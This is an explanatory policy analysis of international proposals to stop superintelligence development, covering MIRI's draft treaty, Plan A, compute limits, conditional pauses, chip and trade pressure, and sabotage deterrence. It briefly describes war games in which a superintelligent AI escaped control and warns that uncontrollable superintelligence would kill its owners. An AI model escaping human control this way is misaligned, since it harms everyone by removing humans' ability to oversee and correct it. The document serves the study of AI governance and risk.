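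MIRI's researchers want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control the model's use as well as further training. The researchers accept that the agreement might not last. Leaders could one day have to choose between the risk that a secret project succeeds and the risk of building superintelligence themselves.

| | Plan A | MIRI draft |
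|---|---|---|
| Capability work | Continues under a shared ceiling, then pauses from the mid-2030s | Large training runs and some research stop at the start |
| What the United States gives up | Its lead in algorithms and much of its lead in compute | Its lead in AI |
| What China gives up | Secrecy, and the chance to overtake the United States in compute | Secrecy, and the chance to overtake the United States in AI |
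| What starts the stop | Leaders who fear that AI is getting out of control | The same, perhaps after milder agreements |
| What ends it | Trustworthy AI, or the collapse of the deal | Proven safety methods and controls on misuse |
| States that refuse | No licensed supply of new chips | Export controls, then sanctions, then disruption of their projects |

Limits on compute become weaker as algorithms improve. MIRI estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the lower limit would produce a model as capable as one trained at the upper limit today. The limit of 16 chips would have to fall below two within two years to give the same protection. A single discovery can also match years of ordinary progress, as the Transformer did when it cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

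MIRI would ban research that leads towards superintelligence but exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars. It thinks only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, so inspectors could interview them and rely on whistleblowers.

Plan A makes research public. A commenter on its announcement argued that someone would probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and that governments should restrict what AI researchers may tell each other. The authors replied that the plan does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. They are open to stricter limits if governments want them and can reduce the harm to public oversight.

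Another commenter asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm. Each could run it in secret, so the agreement would depend on both being too frightened to try. Secrecy keeps dangerous ideas from small groups but leaves them with the two governments that most need to trust each other. Publication would end the two governments' exclusive access but also give small groups the ideas, so it is safer only while superintelligence still needs huge data centres.

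### Smaller agreements and tools

Amodei's September essay offers a graded list of possible agreements instead of a single treaty, from bans on narrow uses of AI to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The November understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in major military operations is near the mild end, since it leaves every laboratory free to train stronger models. A speed limit would slow development without halting it, much like Plan A's rule against rapid self-improvement.

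MIRI also suggests beginning with confidence-building and transparency, as past arms control did. Early agreements could get both governments used to inspections before much depends on them. Meanwhile, however, chips could spread and stronger models could appear, and MIRI warns that these developments would make a later halt harder to enforce.

The "Pacing the Frontier" petition by AI company employees asks governments to build the tools for a slowdown first, which doesn't require anyone to agree yet on when to stop. Alexander estimates the monitoring equipment for Plan A would take one to two years to develop. The 80,000 Hours summary says the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that it would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

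A country that waited for a crisis before developing the equipment would probably be too late, because it could halt alone for perhaps nine or ten months before today's Chinese companies caught up, and the equipment would take longer than that to develop. Governments would then have to rely on cruder methods, such as switching chips off under inspection. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games in which people play governments and companies. The players for the United States and China sometimes agreed to unplug their data centres, but usually only after a superintelligent AI had escaped control.

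### Promising to stop if others do

A country can offer a conditional stop, a commitment to halt if other named countries also halt. In the first invented example, a country that stops first risks a payoff of −2. If country A instead promises to stop only together with B, it risks nothing by making the offer. B can then no longer continue while A stops, so it has to choose between a payoff of 4 if both stop and 0 if both continue, and should accept.

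B has to believe the promise, and it may doubt it because A would get 7 by continuing once B has stopped. A could make its promise more credible by passing a law that takes effect automatically, or by admitting inspectors beforehand. If the situation is a stag hunt, A has no reason to break its word, and a clear public offer may be enough. Even then, if each country has promised to stop after the other, both could wait forever, so they need a common starting date.

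The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 involved both approaches, since the Soviet Union went first and Eisenhower then offered a conditional stop.

If a country agrees to stop only on the condition that others do too, it should name as few countries as possible, because any of them can block the stop by refusing. MIRI estimates that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both the United States and China would probably gain a couple of years before the next-closest developer caught up. An agreement could therefore start with these two countries, which could use that time to bring in the rest.

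Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and approach China afterwards. Richard Ngo partly persuaded him by arguing that domestic concerns may drive AI policy more than the race does. Kokotajlo tentatively suggests requiring companies to use 80% of their compute to serve customers and 20% for research and training, which take up about half today. He guesses that this would slow American progress by 25–50%. He also considers it the most effective way to slow China, because so much Chinese progress depends on American work.

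In Gan's model, a leader that spent 20% of its compute on research would stay ahead of a follower that had a fifth as much compute and spent half of it on research. The leader would need to spend 25% to stay ahead of a pooled Chinese project with half as much compute. So Kokotajlo's proposal is fairly safe for the American lead as long as Chinese companies remain separate.

A rival might accept a joint stop only to slow the other side down. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China could join Plan A while running a secret program, and would benefit even if the program failed, because America would have slowed down. The AI Futures Project had estimated a less than 10% chance that such a program would stay hidden and win, and concluded that it wouldn't be worth trying. This doesn't fully answer the reader, who thinks China would gain enough from the delay alone.

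An agreement that put nearly all of China's chips under inspection would slow China down as well as the United States. China would benefit from the delay only if it used the time better than the United States did, for instance by building its own chip industry. Kokotajlo adds that anyone who thinks a small hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect today's giant data centres to get there in a few months, which would make the present race even more dangerous than a hidden project that broke the agreement.

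### Chips and trade as pressure

MIRI expects most states to join a coalition led by the United States and China once they understand the danger. MIRI researcher Aaron Scher argues in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, whereas a superintelligence that nobody can control would kill its owner too. Governments that accept this argument need little pressure to join, so the difficult cases are the governments that don't accept it.

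The coalition's strongest means of pressure would be the chip supply. Most countries can't make advanced chips, so a coalition that included the main producers could keep them from training frontier models. They would receive chips to run existing AI only if they joined.

Chip controls can only slow AI development in China. Anthropic argues that a shortage of compute is the limiting factor for Chinese laboratories, and that they have stayed close to American ones partly by exploiting loopholes. Controls can work as a threat, but only if China believes the United States will lift them in return for stopping development. If China expects the controls to remain whatever it does, it has more reason to build its own chips and continue.

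Export controls on chips can also make an agreement harder to verify. Kokotajlo points out that smuggling may leave even the Chinese government unsure where its chips are, so it might be unable to prove that it was complying with a deal it wanted. He favors either enforcing the controls properly or repealing them.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that overly strict chip controls on third countries would cut American companies off from major markets and endanger the US lead, while lax controls would let smuggling continue. One option it listed was using chips as leverage with undecided states.

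Trade penalties would make continuing development less profitable. In the invented example, a penalty has to reduce a country's payoff by more than 3 to make continuing alone worse than joining the stop. Suppose lost trade from imposing that penalty lowers the stopped country's payoff while it waits from −2 to −3.5. That country gets 4 if the penalty works and 0 if it resumes development. It should persist only if it thinks the penalty has at least a 47% chance of working.

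Penalties can also backfire. A state cut off from trade has less to lose by speeding up AI development, and may see superintelligence as a way out of its isolation. Large economies can retaliate, as China could by withholding rare earths. The threat of penalties is therefore most useful before the coalition imposes them, and it works only if the other state believes it can escape them by stopping development.

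### Offering a share of the benefits

Both agreements would also reward states for joining. MIRI suggests security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Plan A offers data centres, access to the best models and a share of the wealth they produce. Kokotajlo thinks a country such as Mongolia, which has no AI industry, might gladly host foreign data centres in return for part-ownership and the right to see what they do.

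For a state with no realistic chance of leading, these benefits could easily be worth more than a programme of its own. But they might encourage a more capable state to start a programme so that the coalition would offer it benefits to stop. The benefits also include chips that members could use if they left. Plan A addresses this by keeping those chips within a rival's reach, but that becomes complicated with more than two powers. In Davidson's example, if some of Europe's data centres were within American reach and others within Chinese reach, neither country could shut down a European project alone, and each would have to trust the other to act.

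Other governments may suspect that the coalition exists to keep its leading countries dominant. MIRI's council starts with two members. In Alexander's description of Plan A, other countries become something like observers with little voting power. Commenters on *Is it Actually a Deal?* add that governments able to monitor nearly all AI use could drop the plan's privacy protections and keep the power to monitor.

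Plan A replies that open research would let more companies in more countries reach the frontier, and that every alternative except a complete shutdown would concentrate power further. The share of compute held by countries other than the United States and China supports this reply, since it rises from 12% to 45%. MIRI answers that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. These replies compare the proposals with an unrestrained race, but they don't show that two governments would share control as promised once they were in charge of everyone's chips.

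States that distrust the coalition could instead develop AI together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that countries other than the US and China jointly build frontier AI, citing the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. The project would aim to preserve its members' sovereignty and give them more influence over AI's rules. A US–China agreement that excluded these countries would strengthen the case for such a project, and so create a new developer outside the stop. If the coalition gave them real votes in its decisions, the same partnership could negotiate for its members and bring them into the coalition together.

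### Threats of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a form of deterrence, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, that needs no treaty. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. A state that expects this has less reason to try. MIRI's coalition would also keep the option of disrupting a project if diplomacy and sanctions failed.

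The threat could stop a determined state that doesn't care about trade, because it removes the prize instead of adding a penalty. But the attacker has to judge when to act. Roughly, sabotage is worthwhile if

chance that the project succeeds × harm if it does > chance of war × harm from war.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival's success would do a country 100 units of harm, that sabotage would certainly prevent it, and that an attack carries a 20% chance of a war that would do 200 units of harm. The country should attack if it thinks the project has more than a 40% chance of succeeding. If its spies can only narrow the chance to between 20% and 60%, it may start a needless war or wait too long.

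This is why Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the strategy is harder than its proponents acknowledge. *Is it Actually a Deal?* describes a similar problem with Plan A's threat to destroy a cheat's chips. Radar shows clearly that nuclear missiles are in the air, but a warning about AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree about whether a project has become dangerous.

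A state that expects an attack can also hide its project, move it underground or try to finish sooner. Each response makes the project harder to monitor, and rushing leaves less time for safety work. Clear warnings would reduce the risk of a mistake. If the coalition announced which activities would provoke sabotage and offered chips and inspections as an alternative, a refusing state could avoid an attack without giving up everything.

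Sabotage would be more dangerous against a state outside the agreement than against a member that cheats. Under Plan A, members put their new data centres abroad so that a rival can seize them with less risk of war. A state that refuses to join keeps its data centres at home, so attacking them would mean attacking its territory.
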